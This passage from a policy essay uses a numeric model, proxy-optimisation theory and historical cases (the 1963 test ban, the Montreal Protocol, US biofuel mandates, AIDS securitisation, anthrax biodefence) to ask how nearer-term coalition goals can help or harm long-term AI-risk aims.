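The last mechanism is withdrawal. The security partner can lose interest and stop its support without turning hostile. In his 1983 article, Yandle lists four changes that can end a group's demand for a regulation: new technology, population shifts, unexpected changes in costs, and new information about what the rule does. Microwave and satellite links, for example, weakened the case for AT&T's telephone monopoly. They also made the monopoly less attractive to AT&T, because regulation kept the company out of newer, more profitable markets that its inventions had helped create.

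A change of government can have the same effect. Susan Dudley writes in *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) that, in her experience of several administrations, the moral arguments that win can vary dramatically from one to the next. Mahoney and Thelen see this instability as normal for any institution that rests on a coalition, because the institution is unlikely to last unless its beneficiaries keep mobilising support for it.

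Sam Winter-Levy pointed out that Washington could withdraw its support for chip location checks. A trade deal with China could end its interest in them within weeks, without changing how many people worry about losing control of AI.

### A worked example

A policy can harm the long-term aim while the security partner remains fully satisfied. In a simple model, a policy has 10 units of money and official attention to divide. Some go to enforcement, *e*, such as finding smuggled chips, which both the partner and the long-term advocates value. The rest, *r*, go to speeding up AI development at home, which only the partner values. The advocates think faster development is harmful and count each unit spent on it as cancelling one unit of enforcement, so the policy's long-term value is *e* − *r*, compared with zero for having no policy.

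The partner controls the split and maximises 4√*e* + 3√*r*. The square roots mean that each extra unit of enforcement or development adds less than the one before. The partner does best when the last unit of enforcement adds as much as the last unit of development, which happens when 2/√*e* = 1.5/√*r*, or *e*/*r* = 16/9. It therefore puts 6.4 units into enforcement and 3.6 into development, which gives a long-term value of +2.8. The advocates would have preferred 10 and 0, but they are better off than with no policy.

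If the partner's weights change from 4 and 3 to 3 and 4, the split reverses and the long-term value falls to −2.8. The weights might change because a new government cares more about staying ahead or because companies have lobbied for subsidies.

| Partner's weights on *e* and *r* | Legal floor | *e* | *r* | Partner's satisfaction | Long-term value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 3 | None | 6.4 | 3.6 | 15.8 | +2.8 |
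| 3 and 4 | None | 3.6 | 6.4 | 15.8 | −2.8 |
| 3 and 4 | *e* at least 6 | 6 | 4 | 15.3 | +2 |
| 0 and 4 | None | 0 | 10 | 12.6 | −10 |
| 0 and 4 | *e* at least 6 | 6 | 4 | 8 | +2 |

The partner's satisfaction is 15.8 both before and after the weights change, so advocates who judged the policy by their allies' satisfaction would not notice the change. More funding would not help them either. With weights *a* and *b*, the long-term value is 10(*a*² − *b*²)/(*a*² + *b*²), so its sign depends only on which weight is larger, and doubling the budget after the change would double the harm.

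A law that requires at least 6 units of enforcement restores the long-term value to +2 and lowers the partner's satisfaction by only about 3%. The best time to ask for this minimum is at the start, when the partner already intends to spend 6.4 units on enforcement and loses nothing by agreeing, rather than a year later, when agreeing would be a concession.

The legal floor is much weaker if the partner stops caring about enforcement altogether. The partner then gets about 37% less satisfaction than it could without the floor, so it has a strong reason to repeal the law. A legal minimum can bind a partner whose priorities have shifted somewhat, but probably not one that has lost interest.

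The model leaves out a good deal, and some of the omissions could change its verdict:

- **The harm from faster development is uncertain.** Longtermists have disagreed about whether faster AI progress is even bad. If a unit of development did only half as much harm as a unit of enforcement does good, the policy would still be slightly useful after the weights change, with a long-term value of +0.4.
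- **The partner might spend the money on development anyway.** If the alternative to the policy were 10 units of development, scoring −10, then even the bad split at −2.8 would be an improvement.
- **Enforcement has a constant value to the advocates.** In reality, the first location checks probably matter more than the last.
- **Spending is not the same as results.** Merton's officials could meet a legal floor by filling in forms.
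- **There is one partner and one decision.** The model has no foreign governments to respond to the policy, no companies, no courts, and no chance for either side to persuade the other.

The numbers don't indicate how large the danger is in any real policy. They do show that the sign can change without bad faith or a change in the law.

### When should we expect harm?

In the worked example, the partner wants something the advocates oppose, but a partner who merely does not care can also cause trouble. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth asks when maximising a proxy makes things worse overall, starting from a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell built for the problem of giving AI systems the right goals.

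In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that matters. True utility depends on all the features, and the proxy depends on only some. Each feature has a minimum, and resources are limited, so at some point having more of one feature means having less of another. They proved that if a process keeps improving the proxy and settles at the highest value it can reach, every feature the proxy leaves out ends up at its minimum. If one of those features were still above its minimum, reducing it would free resources for a feature the proxy includes, and the proxy could rise further.

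This can leave people worse or better off, depending on where they start. In one of Neth's examples, true utility is *x* + *y*, the proxy is *x* alone, and the limit on resources is 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. Maximising the proxy reduces *y* to its minimum of zero and raises *x* to about 4.25. People who started with 3 of each, for a total of 6, end up worse off. People who started with 2 of each end up slightly better off, because *y* cannot fall below zero. In Neth's words, "The lower bound rescues us." The legal floor in the worked example limits the loss in the same way, but somebody has to enact it.

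Neth then gives a condition, which he calls Actual Balance, under which pushing a proxy to its limit must eventually leave people worse off than if they had done nothing. It holds when some feature that the proxy leaves out is above its minimum today, and every achievable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, requires only that the best achievable state keeps at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Pushing the proxy to its limit is then certain to miss the best outcome, though it may still improve on the present.

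Applying this to a proxy goal means asking what the security partner's objective leaves out. It may leave out the time that American developers spend testing models before release, and contact between American and Chinese safety researchers. Officials who cared only about stopping smugglers and staying ahead would have reasons to give up both. Actual Balance holds for testing if the world would be in more danger without any testing than it is now, however few chips were smuggled. That seems very plausible. It is less clear that Actual Balance holds for the research contacts, whose value so far is harder to establish.

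The theorem describes where the process ends, though, and doesn't show how soon the harm begins. Governments also rarely maximise anything for long, because budgets run out and rival agencies interfere. Neth accepts that a lack of control might prevent the worst outcome but thinks relying on it is unwise. A modest rule for exported chips is therefore less worrying than a national campaign in which every agency has to help America win.

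Neth considers two practical remedies. One is to keep changing the proxy so that it tracks whatever matters most at the time, but this requires measuring the things that were too hard to measure in the first place. The other is to stop pursuing the proxy when things start to get worse, which requires knowing only the direction of change. He finds the second remedy plausible for public policy, but notes that there may be legal or institutional reasons to continue anyway.

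It is hard to tell even whether catastrophic risk is rising or falling. A health agency can count deaths every year, but there are no such figures for a catastrophe that has not happened, and the risk could double without anyone noticing. Advocates would have to watch for earlier signs, such as whether officials still fund inspections or developers have cut their testing time.

Neth also distinguishes two measures of the loss from pursuing a proxy. Ideal loss compares the result with the best achievable outcome, and actual loss compares it with the status quo. In the worked example, the advocates' best outcome scores 10, so the original policy has an ideal loss of 7.2, but it is still a gain of 2.8 over having no policy. After the weights change, the ideal loss is 12.8 and the actual loss is 2.8. Critics and supporters of the same policy can both be right if the critics are comparing it with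 the best outcome and the supporters are comparing it with the status quo. For an advocate deciding whether to back a bill, the comparison with what would otherwise happen usually matters more.

### Five tests

These mechanisms suggest five questions to ask of any proposed proxy goal.

1. **How directly does the policy serve the long-term aim?** Every extra step is another place for the measure and the aim to separate. If a path has four steps and each has a 70% chance of working given the ones before it, the whole path has only a 24% chance.
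2. **Does it serve the aim at the strength the partner prefers?** Advocates tend to assess the version they would write themselves. The partner may want something too weak to matter for the long-term aim, or may push the policy well past the point where it helps.
3. **Who will control it later?** The people who interpret, fund and enforce a rule can convert it, and companies can capture it through its details. A narrow purpose written into the law makes conversion harder, including the kind that advocates hope for.
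4. **Will it outlast a change of government?** A statute is harder to remove than an executive order, but a statute can drift. The policy has to keep its effect as well as its place in the law, and that usually takes a partner who still wants it.
5. **Does it raise other risks?** Money for faster development is the obvious case. An emergency switch for data centres could concentrate power, and presenting AI as a matter of national survival could speed up a race.

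Some failures are worse than others, so the answers should not simply be added up. A policy that fails only the fourth test may do some good for a few years and then stop working, which wastes effort but leaves the world no worse off. A policy that fails the fifth test can do more harm the better it does on the other four, because its directness, strength and durability also apply to the new danger it creates.

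## Did arms control and ozone protection advance through nearer concerns?

Allies can also leave a coalition because it gave them what they wanted. In 1963 the American movement against nuclear testing helped win a treaty that stopped most radioactive fallout. Its leaders had hoped to end the arms race, but many supporters mainly wanted to protect their children from fallout, and the movement soon shrank. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, also drew on nearer concerns, including one company's profits, but governments kept making it stricter.

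### Milk, teeth and the arms race

In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb tested in the Pacific exploded with almost twice the expected force. The fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and contributed to the death of one of its crew, according to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003). By 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions, was appearing in American wheat and milk.

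Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, argued after Hiroshima that humanity could survive only under a world government. In 1957 he helped found the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE, and wrote its first newspaper advertisement, which called on all countries to stop nuclear testing immediately. As Wittner recounts in *Looking Back*, Cousins wrote that this would end the contamination and also provide "a place to begin on the larger question of armaments control". The test ban was a proxy goal in the full sense because it mattered to parents who wanted clean milk and its advocates publicly presented it as a step toward disarmament.

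The movement's most famous evidence came from the baby teeth of children in St Louis. Strontium-90 behaves like calcium in the body, so children who drink contaminated milk store it in their bones and teeth, and scientists could measure it in the baby teeth they lost. Schools, churches and scout groups helped to collect 320,000 teeth, according to Alvarez and Mangano (2022). *Incisors in the heartland*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that the results suggested St Louis children born in 1963 had, on average, 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950. Eric Reiss, a physician, presented the findings to the Senate in support of the treaty.

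The tooth survey more plausibly helped with ratification, as Alvarez and Mangano claim, than with starting negotiations. The Becker Medical Library at Washington University, whose dental school tested the teeth, says early results helped persuade President Kennedy to negotiate, but the nuclear powers had been negotiating since 1958. Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) also cites a poll from late 1959, when the collection was only about a year old, in which 77% of Americans already wanted a temporary halt to testing to continue.

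### Why the treaty left out underground tests

Governments had their own reasons to want a test ban. President Eisenhower worried about America's image, and complained in 1954 that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and worried especially about China. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, feared a nuclear-armed West Germany. But America's Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing in every environment.

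At first the negotiators wanted to ban all tests. In 1958 scientists from both sides concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton (equal to 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. But a small underground explosion looks much like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the Americans insisted on visiting suspicious sites. A few months later they announced that earthquakes would be even harder to rule out than the scientists had thought. They were wrong because Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, and the analysts' work was so secret that it took years for anyone to find the error.

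The two sides then bargained over the number of inspections. The Americans wanted 20 a year, later came down to between eight and ten, and by 1963 Kennedy would consider five. Khrushchev offered two or three. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. In July 1963 he withdrew his offer and told the American and British negotiators that he would not accept any inspections.

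As an alternative, he had already suggested banning tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Eisenhower had offered an atmospheric ban in 1959, and the Soviets had turned it down. This time the negotiators finished the treaty in ten days. In his *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), Kennedy said that it "prohibits only those tests that we ourselves can police".

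Underground testing also had powerful defenders in Washington. Kennedy won the Joint Chiefs' support by promising an aggressive underground programme and more money for the weapons laboratories, according to Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (2003). The Senate then approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. This was a major concession for anyone who wanted to end the arms race, because the government had won support for the proxy goal by committing more money to weapons development.

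### What happened to the tests and the fallout

The yearly counts in the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* (1997) give the following totals for the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain in the five years on either side of 1963.

| Where they tested | 1958–62 | 1964–68 |
|---|---|---|
| Above ground or under water | 276 | 0 |
| Underground | 86 | 307 |
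| Total | 362 | 307 |

The earlier period is an unusual baseline because it includes both a halt in testing of almost three years and the record year of 1962. Even so, the main change was in where countries tested. The total number of tests fell by only 15%, and the American total rose from 183 to 229. The three countries carried out nearly 1,200 more underground tests between 1964 and 1992.

Parents, however, got the reduction in fallout they had asked for. The world's average yearly radiation dose from atmospheric tests peaked in 1963 at 0.15 millisieverts, about 7% of the natural dose, and later fell to about 0.005, according to the radiation protection association IRPA. France and China did not sign the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980, but on a much smaller scale. The health gain was probably large. A study by American health agencies,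 cited by Burr and Montford, tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

### Did the health success prevent a full ban?

Kimball and Boese think that the treaty weakened public pressure for a complete ban by removing the most visible and offensive part of the arms race. Boyer's history supports this view. In 1959, 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. By 1965 only 16% did. The Student Peace Union had attracted hundreds of delegates to its conventions, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and it disbanded. According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, the St Louis group renamed itself the Committee for Environmental Information and moved on to other kinds of pollution. This was a sensible choice for people who were mainly concerned about contamination. Bernard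 Feld, an arms control specialist, concluded in 1975 that the treaty may have been an "ecological blessing" but was "an arms-control disaster".

The treaty was not the only reason for the decline. Relations between the superpowers improved after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which gave people some reason to worry less about war. Boyer also points to publicity for peaceful nuclear power and to a nuclear strategy so technical that outsiders could hardly follow it. The Vietnam War drew activists away and split SANE, from which Cousins resigned in 1967, according to EBSCO. But the war cannot explain the collapse of the Student Peace Union, which came a year before American combat troops arrived in Vietnam. The treaty and the better relations that came with it are more likely causes, though the polls cannot separate their effects.

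Other writers see the 1963 treaty as a first step. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits it with laying the groundwork for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996, which forbids all nuclear explosions. In the preamble to the 1963 treaty, the three governments promised to keep negotiating towards an end to all tests. The background paper *1995 Review and Extension Conference* notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recalled that promise. In 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely and called for a complete test ban by the following year, so the 1963 promise did give countries without nuclear weapons a commitment to hold the nuclear powers to.

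Still, 33 years passed between the two test bans. In that time the Cold War ended and seismologists became much better at detecting small explosions, and either change probably mattered more than a line in the 1963 treaty's preamble. The 1996 treaty is also not yet in force. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. It has worked better as a norm, since North Korea is the only country known to have tested since 1998.

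The answer depends partly on what else was possible in 1963. Khrushchev had refused all inspections, and the Senate was very unlikely to accept a full test ban without them. The realistic alternative that summer was no treaty, and compared with that the treaty was a clear gain. Perhaps continued fear of fallout would have forced a full ban a few years later, but rejecting the treaty for that reason would have meant leaving children exposed to fallout to keep their parents pressing for a full ban. The better criticism is that the treaty included no way to reach a full ban once the parents stopped pressing for one.

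### Why DuPont changed sides

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were the standard chemicals in refrigerators, air conditioners and many spray cans. High in the atmosphere they release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The main nearer concern was skin cancer. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would bring the United States benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of about $21 billion. By the same estimate, the country would have gained more than $1 trillion even if it had been the only one to cut CFCs.

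DuPont, the dominant producer of CFCs, sold $600 million worth a year, about a quarter of the world's supply. DuPont said in 1986 that it had earlier opposed further regulation because it expected ozone loss to be gradual and thought there was time to do the research first. According to Smith (1998), the company led the industry's opposition to new controls until about 1985, then lobbied from 1986 to 1988, first for a quick agreement and then for a stronger one.

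As late as March 1988, DuPont's chairman said that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts in CFCs and that the company would not stop making them. A panel led by NASA then reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Three weeks after the chairman's statement, DuPont announced that it would phase out the most damaging CFCs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

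Profit was also a motive. CFCs were cheap and no longer very profitable, and customers had little reason to buy more expensive substitutes while CFCs were still available. A worldwide limit would raise the price of CFCs and create a market for the substitutes, which DuPont was well placed to supply. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* quotes Michael Parr, a DuPont manager, who explained that in his industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle". DuPont was thus a useful bootlegger, in Yandle's sense.

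Sources disagree about how far this interest caused the agreement. Greenpeace's *Du Pont* argues that the company had always planned to dominate the market for replacements once regulation came. Falkner (2005) argues more generally that companies do not merely obey rules written by governments, because they control much of the technology that determines which rules are practical. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) gives DuPont's interests a large role but also credits the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole and the threat of domestic regulation.

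Maxwell and Briscoe's mixed explanation fits the timing best. Substitutes were worth little to DuPont until it expected limits on CFCs, so the profit motive cannot explain why governments were considering limits. But it helps explain why DuPont, the industry's most powerful opponent of controls, came to support them, and it probably made the agreement faster and stricter.

It also affected the details. The replacements included hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. If the treaty had never been amended, it would have protected the ozone layer while adding to global warming.

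### How the ozone treaty tightened

The 1987 agreement was modest. It required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century and to freeze their use of halons, which are found in fire extinguishers. It also contained three provisions that made later cuts easier.

One was a set of trade rules. Members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty's start, according to the 1987 text in East Germany's official gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989). The treaty also discouraged exports to non-members through the way it measured each country's consumption:

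consumption = production + imports − exports

From 1993, members could no longer subtract exports to non-members when calculating their consumption. Suppose a country made 100 tonnes, imported 10 and exported 30, of which 20 went to non-members. Its consumption would have been 80 tonnes under the old rule and 100 under the new one, so every tonne it sold to a non-member used up a tonne of its own allowance. This would make it harder for countries that stayed out to buy CFCs, and they also could not sell their own to members. They therefore had a reason to join even if they cared little about ozone.

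Another provision required members to assess the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using the latest science. These reviews put the subject back on the agenda without anyone having to rebuild a protest movement.

The last was a quick way to act on those reviews. Members could adjust the limits on chemicals already in the treaty, by a special majority if they failed to reach consensus, and the new limits bound everyone without another ratification. In 1990 they agreed to end the use of CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries to 1996. The 1992 adjustments became binding on all members in September 1993, according to a treaty handbook reproduced by zakonpravo.kz. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment, which binds only countries that ratify it. Even so, the treaty has grown from two groups of chemicals to ten. Members added HFCs in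 2016, and DuPont had supported phasing those out too.

The Montreal Protocol has produced unusually good results for an environmental treaty. By 2022 countries had phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it banned, according to a United Nations assessment. The encyclopedia entry *Montreal Protocol* cites projections that the ozone layer will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 in much of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

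The treaty has also greatly limited warming, because CFCs are strong greenhouse gases. Guus Velders and colleagues estimated in 2007 that by 2010 it would have cut emissions by five or six times the target for the first round of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. According to the UN assessment, the cuts in HFCs should avoid another 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. But the early climate gains were mostly luck, since governments signed the treaty to save the ozone layer and deliberately used it to protect the climate only later, with the HFC cuts.

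### Could the test ban have tightened too?

The 1963 treaty could be amended only with the consent of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. When other members tried to turn it into a full test ban at a 1991 conference, the United States and Britain blocked them. The treaty had no scheduled reviews, and it imposed no trade penalty on France or China for staying out.

In the spring of 1960 the negotiators came close to a different treaty, which would have banned all but small underground tests and temporarily halted the small ones while scientists worked on detection. Such a treaty could have included a size limit that fell every few years as seismology improved. By the 1990s scientists could detect explosions of about one kiloton with high probability, so the limit might have become very low without any new burst of public fear.

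The same idea applies to AI rules that use a fixed threshold, such as a number of chips or arithmetic operations. A law could require a review every two years and let an agency change the threshold without a new act of Congress. As with a legal floor on enforcement, it is best to ask for this at the start. But an agency could also use this power to loosen the rule, so the law would need to specify the purpose of the reviews.

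The two treaties differed in incentives as well as design. Stricter ozone rules enlarged DuPont's market for substitutes, which gave a powerful company a reason to support the next round of cuts. A stricter test ban would have taken work away from the weapons laboratories, which had no substitute for testing in 1963.

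## What happened when fuel and disease policy were tied to national security?

Unlike DuPont, American corn growers gained most from the weakest environmental rules. The part of the country's biofuel mandate that they supplied required the smallest emissions cuts. It reached its full size, while the fuel that was supposed to cut emissions most has barely been produced. Tying disease policy to security worked better, but hospitals still ran short of masks in 2020 after almost two decades of spending on defense against bioterrorism.

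### A mandate with several purposes

The Energy Policy Act of 2005 created the Renewable Fuel Standard, which requires American transport fuel to contain a minimum amount of renewable fuel each year. Congress expanded it in the Energy Independence and Security Act of 2007. The goals at the time included reducing dependence on foreign oil, increasing the use of biofuels and stabilizing fuel prices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (2015). Farmers wanted a larger market for corn. The 2007 law also served a climate aim by requiring each class of renewable fuel to cause lower greenhouse gas emissions than gasoline or diesel, counting emissions from both producing and burning the fuel.

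The first law required 4 billion gallons in 2006, rising to 7.5 billion in 2012. The second raised the target to 36 billion gallons by 2022. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs the programme, could lower these volumes under certain conditions. An updated overview, the Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (2026), gives both the original targets and the EPA's final figures. For 2022 they were as follows, in billions of gallons:

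| Fuel | Target in the 2007 law | EPA's final figure | Required cut in emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, mostly corn ethanol | 15 | 15 | 20%, with older plants exempt |
| Cellulosic, from stalks, grass and wood | 16 | 0.63 | 60% |
| Other advanced fuels | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Total | 36 | 20.63 | |

The entire shortfall was in cellulosic fuel. Congress had set targets for an industry that hardly existed, and the law required the EPA to cut the cellulosic requirement to whatever producers were likely to make. In 2013 the EPA cut it from a billion gallons to about 800,000. If the fuel missing in 2022 had replaced gasoline and only just met the required 60% cut in emissions, it would have saved roughly 70 million tonnes of carbon dioxide that year. Most of the small amount that now counts as cellulosic fuel is gas from sources such as landfills, which few vehicles can run on.

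Corn ethanol grew from 9.3 billion gallons in 2008 to 16.1 billion in 2018, according to the *Preliminary Rebuttal to PNAS Report* (2022) by the Renewable Fuels Association, the ethanol industry's trade body.

### Is corn ethanol better than gasoline?

In 2010 the EPA forecast that by 2022 corn ethanol would cause 21% lower emissions than gasoline, just above the required 20% reduction. *Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard* (Lark, Hendricks and colleagues, 2022) checked part of that forecast against what farmers did between 2008 and 2016.

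Researchers compared actual events with a scenario in which Congress had kept the smaller 2005 mandate. The difference was 5.5 billion gallons (20.8 billion litres) of ethanol a year. Using a statistical model of crop markets, they estimated that this extra demand raised the price of corn by 31% and the prices of soybeans and wheat by about 20%. Based on farmers' past responses to prices, they estimated that the higher prices led to 2.1 million more hectares of cropland than there would otherwise have been, partly because farmers ploughed up grassland and partly because they retired fewer fields. Ploughing grassland releases carbon stored in soil and plants.

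Lark and colleagues converted this into emissions per megajoule of energy in the fuel:

- The change in land use released 398 million tonnes of carbon dioxide or its equivalent. Spread over 30 years of the extra ethanol, that is 29.7 grams per megajoule.
- Extra fertiliser released nitrous oxide, a strong greenhouse gas, which added 9 grams and brought the total to 38.7.
- The EPA's forecast for ethanol was 73.2 grams, and it had counted changes in American land use as a saving of 3.8. Replacing that saving with the new figure gives 73.2 + 3.8 + 38.7 = 115.7 grams.
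- Gasoline causes 93.1 grams, so ethanol comes out 24% worse.

The estimated rise in corn prices is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 70%, and Lark and colleagues did not carry this uncertainty through to their results for land and carbon. They also left out effects on land abroad beyond those already in the EPA's forecast.

The Renewable Fuels Association replied on the day of publication that American cropland had shrunk since 2007, and that farmers had met most of the new demand through higher yields. This doesn't refute the study, because without the mandate cropland might have shrunk further. The association also pointed out that the law bars ethanol producers from using crops grown on newly cleared land, but a farmer can sell corn from an existing field to an ethanol plant and clear new land to grow food.

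Taheripour, Mueller and colleagues (2022) raised a stronger objection. The group included government modellers from Argonne National Laboratory, whose GREET model is a standard tool for estimating fuel emissions. In *Comments on "Environmental Outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard"*, they argued that much of the supposed grassland was farmland lying idle for a few years, which has little stored carbon to lose. They thought Lark and colleagues had probably overestimated soil losses by a factor of two to eight and counted the nitrous oxide twice.

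The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) later made a similar argument about land in the Conservation Reserve Program, which pays farmers to keep fields out of production for 10 to 15 years. When that land is ploughed again, the soil can lose only the carbon it gained while it rested, plus whatever was there before. In its *Review of Recent PNAS Publication on GHG Impacts of Corn Ethanol* (2022), USDA calculated that the study's losses implied a gain of 4.85 tonnes per acre a year over 15 years of rest, compared with about 0.4 tonnes in the department's own model.

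In *Reply to Taheripour et al* (2022), Lark and colleagues said they had measured the amount of converted land with a federal survey that identifies conservation land and pasture, and had used satellite images only to find likely locations. Many of the grasslands behind their soil estimates had been farmed before. They also said the EPA had counted nitrous oxide from land-use change separately from ordinary farm emissions, so replacing the land-use figure did not count those emissions twice. As far as they knew, nobody had rigorously checked the rival soil figures against field measurements.

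A further exchange narrowed the dispute, which was mostly about how much carbon each hectare loses. Falconi and colleagues argued in *Inconsistencies in domestic land use change study* (2022) that the hypothetical corn prices were unrealistically low and that established economic models gave smaller effects. Lark and colleagues answered in *Reply to Falconi et al* (2022) that their estimates for prices and land area were within the range of other studies.

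The answer also depends on the model used to estimate the rest of ethanol's emissions. The last column below gives a rough calculation that accepts the critics' main corrections. It divides the land carbon by a factor of two to eight and leaves out the disputed nitrous oxide.

| Model for the other emissions | Original result, compared with gasoline | With Lark and colleagues' figure | With the critics' corrections |
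|---|---|---|---|
| EPA, 2010 | 21% lower | 24% higher | 1–13% lower |
| California regulators | 24% lower | 12.5% higher | 13–25% lower |
| GREET | 42% lower | 3% lower | 29–41% lower |

With the EPA's 2010 model, corn ethanol fails the 20% test even if the critics are right about the soil. With GREET, it passes easily if they are right and still narrowly beats gasoline if they are wrong. The 24% figure is therefore too uncertain to show whether corn ethanol is worse than gasoline. But even the favourable results fall well short of the 60% cut Congress expected from cellulosic fuel.

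### Why the mandate survived

In March 2026 the EPA set the highest volumes in the programme's history, 25.8 billion gallons for 2026 and 26 billion for 2027. The EPA's announcement (2026) promised to raise farm income by $3 billion to $4 billion and reduce dependence on foreign oil by about 300,000 barrels a day, roughly 1.5% of the oil Americans use, but did not mention climate change.

The law made this easy because Congress set most renewable fuel volumes only up to 2022 and left later ones to the EPA. Congress required the agency to consider factors including climate, energy security, costs and rural development, but didn't say how much each should count. In the final rule, *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2026), the EPA put a money value on only two of the effects it considered, costs and energy security.

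Corn ethanol can reduce oil imports as much as cellulosic fuel with the same energy content. Officials who wanted to import less oil therefore had little reason to give up a working programme over its disappointing climate benefit, and neither did corn growers, who preferred ethanol made from corn. By 2026, companies had also built enough plants to make more than 18 billion gallons of corn ethanol a year, and the EPA expected these investments to keep ethanol in use even without the mandate.

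Some members of Congress have introduced bills to repeal the standard, but it has loyal defenders. *Poll Shows Record Support for RFS* (Zimmerman, 2026) reported that 74% of registered voters supported it, although the poll came from the ethanol industry. In October the head of the EPA announced at an Iowa ethanol plant a proposal to make refiners compensate in full for the latest exemptions given to small refineries (AgWired, *EPA Proposes Full SRE Volume Reallocation*, 2026).

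Like the ozone treaty, the law provided for regular scientific reviews, and it let the EPA adjust volumes if the programme caused severe environmental harm. But such reviews do little unless someone with influence wants to act on them, and when Lark and colleagues wrote, the agency had never changed a volume because of a fuel's environmental performance.

Earlier administrations also tried to convert the programme to benefit the climate. They worked on giving fuel credits for renewable electricity used in cars, which could have turned a farm programme into a subsidy for electric vehicles. In 2026, the EPA under President Trump removed electricity from the programme, arguing that the law covers only liquid and gaseous fuels.

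### AIDS at the Security Council

In January 2000 the United Nations Security Council debated AIDS in Africa, its first meeting on a health issue. In July it passed Resolution 1308, warning that the epidemic, if unchecked, "may pose a risk to stability and security". The Council made modest practical requests, asking for better HIV prevention training for peacekeepers and encouraging governments to offer their personnel education, treatment, and voluntary, confidential testing.

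In *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?* (2006), the political scientist Stefan Elbe weighed the benefits and dangers of securitising AIDS, which means presenting it as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. He thought securitisation could bring AIDS programmes more attention and money, but could also move the work from civil society to armies and intelligence agencies, which have the power to override patients' civil liberties.

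He also worried about who would receive help. If a government treats AIDS mainly as a threat to the state, it has a reason to give soldiers and officials treatment first. A foreign donor may lose interest in countries that don't matter to its own security. Describing an illness as an overwhelming threat also makes it harder to persuade people that those who have it are ordinary neighbours and colleagues.

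Elbe still supported some security arguments. In another article, he argued that recognising the security side of AIDS could help bring the response up to the scale of the epidemic, and that armed forces should be involved because soldiers are at high risk of infection and can spread the virus. Selgelid and Enemark, in *Infectious Diseases, Security and Ethics*, consider a stricter rule that would reserve the language of security for fast-spreading diseases, since emergency measures can suspend ordinary rights. HIV spreads slowly, so it would probably fail that test.

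It is hard to say how much the security argument achieved. Spending on AIDS in poorer countries rose about tenfold during the 2000s, but activists were campaigning for treatment at the same time and drug prices were falling. When President George W. Bush announced the largest new programme in 2003, worth $15 billion over five years, he called it "a work of mercy". UN agencies never came to treat AIDS mainly as a security issue. This limited the gains Elbe hoped for and probably also the harm he feared.

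### What the anthrax letters paid for

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from about $600 million in 2001 to more than $5 billion a year. In 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for Project BioShield, which bought drugs and vaccines against possible weapons such as anthrax and smallpox.

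Researchers at the UPMC Center for Health Security, who analysed the budgets each year, found in the early 2010s that about nine-tenths of the wider biodefence spending went to programmes that also had other purposes, such as hospital preparedness and research on infectious disease. That is an upper limit on the share that helped against natural outbreaks, because a programme with two purposes can still spend most of its money on one.

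In 2005 more than 700 microbiologists signed an open letter complaining that the National Institutes of Health had increased grants for research on a few microbes likely to be used as weapons from 33 to almost 500 in about five years, while grants for work on other disease-causing microbes fell. The institutes answered that the biodefence money was new and had not been taken from other research.

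The spending may also have created risks. The FBI concluded that the anthrax had come from a scientist at an American army biodefence laboratory, though a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where it came from. If the FBI was right, paying more people to work with dangerous pathogens made another such attack easier.

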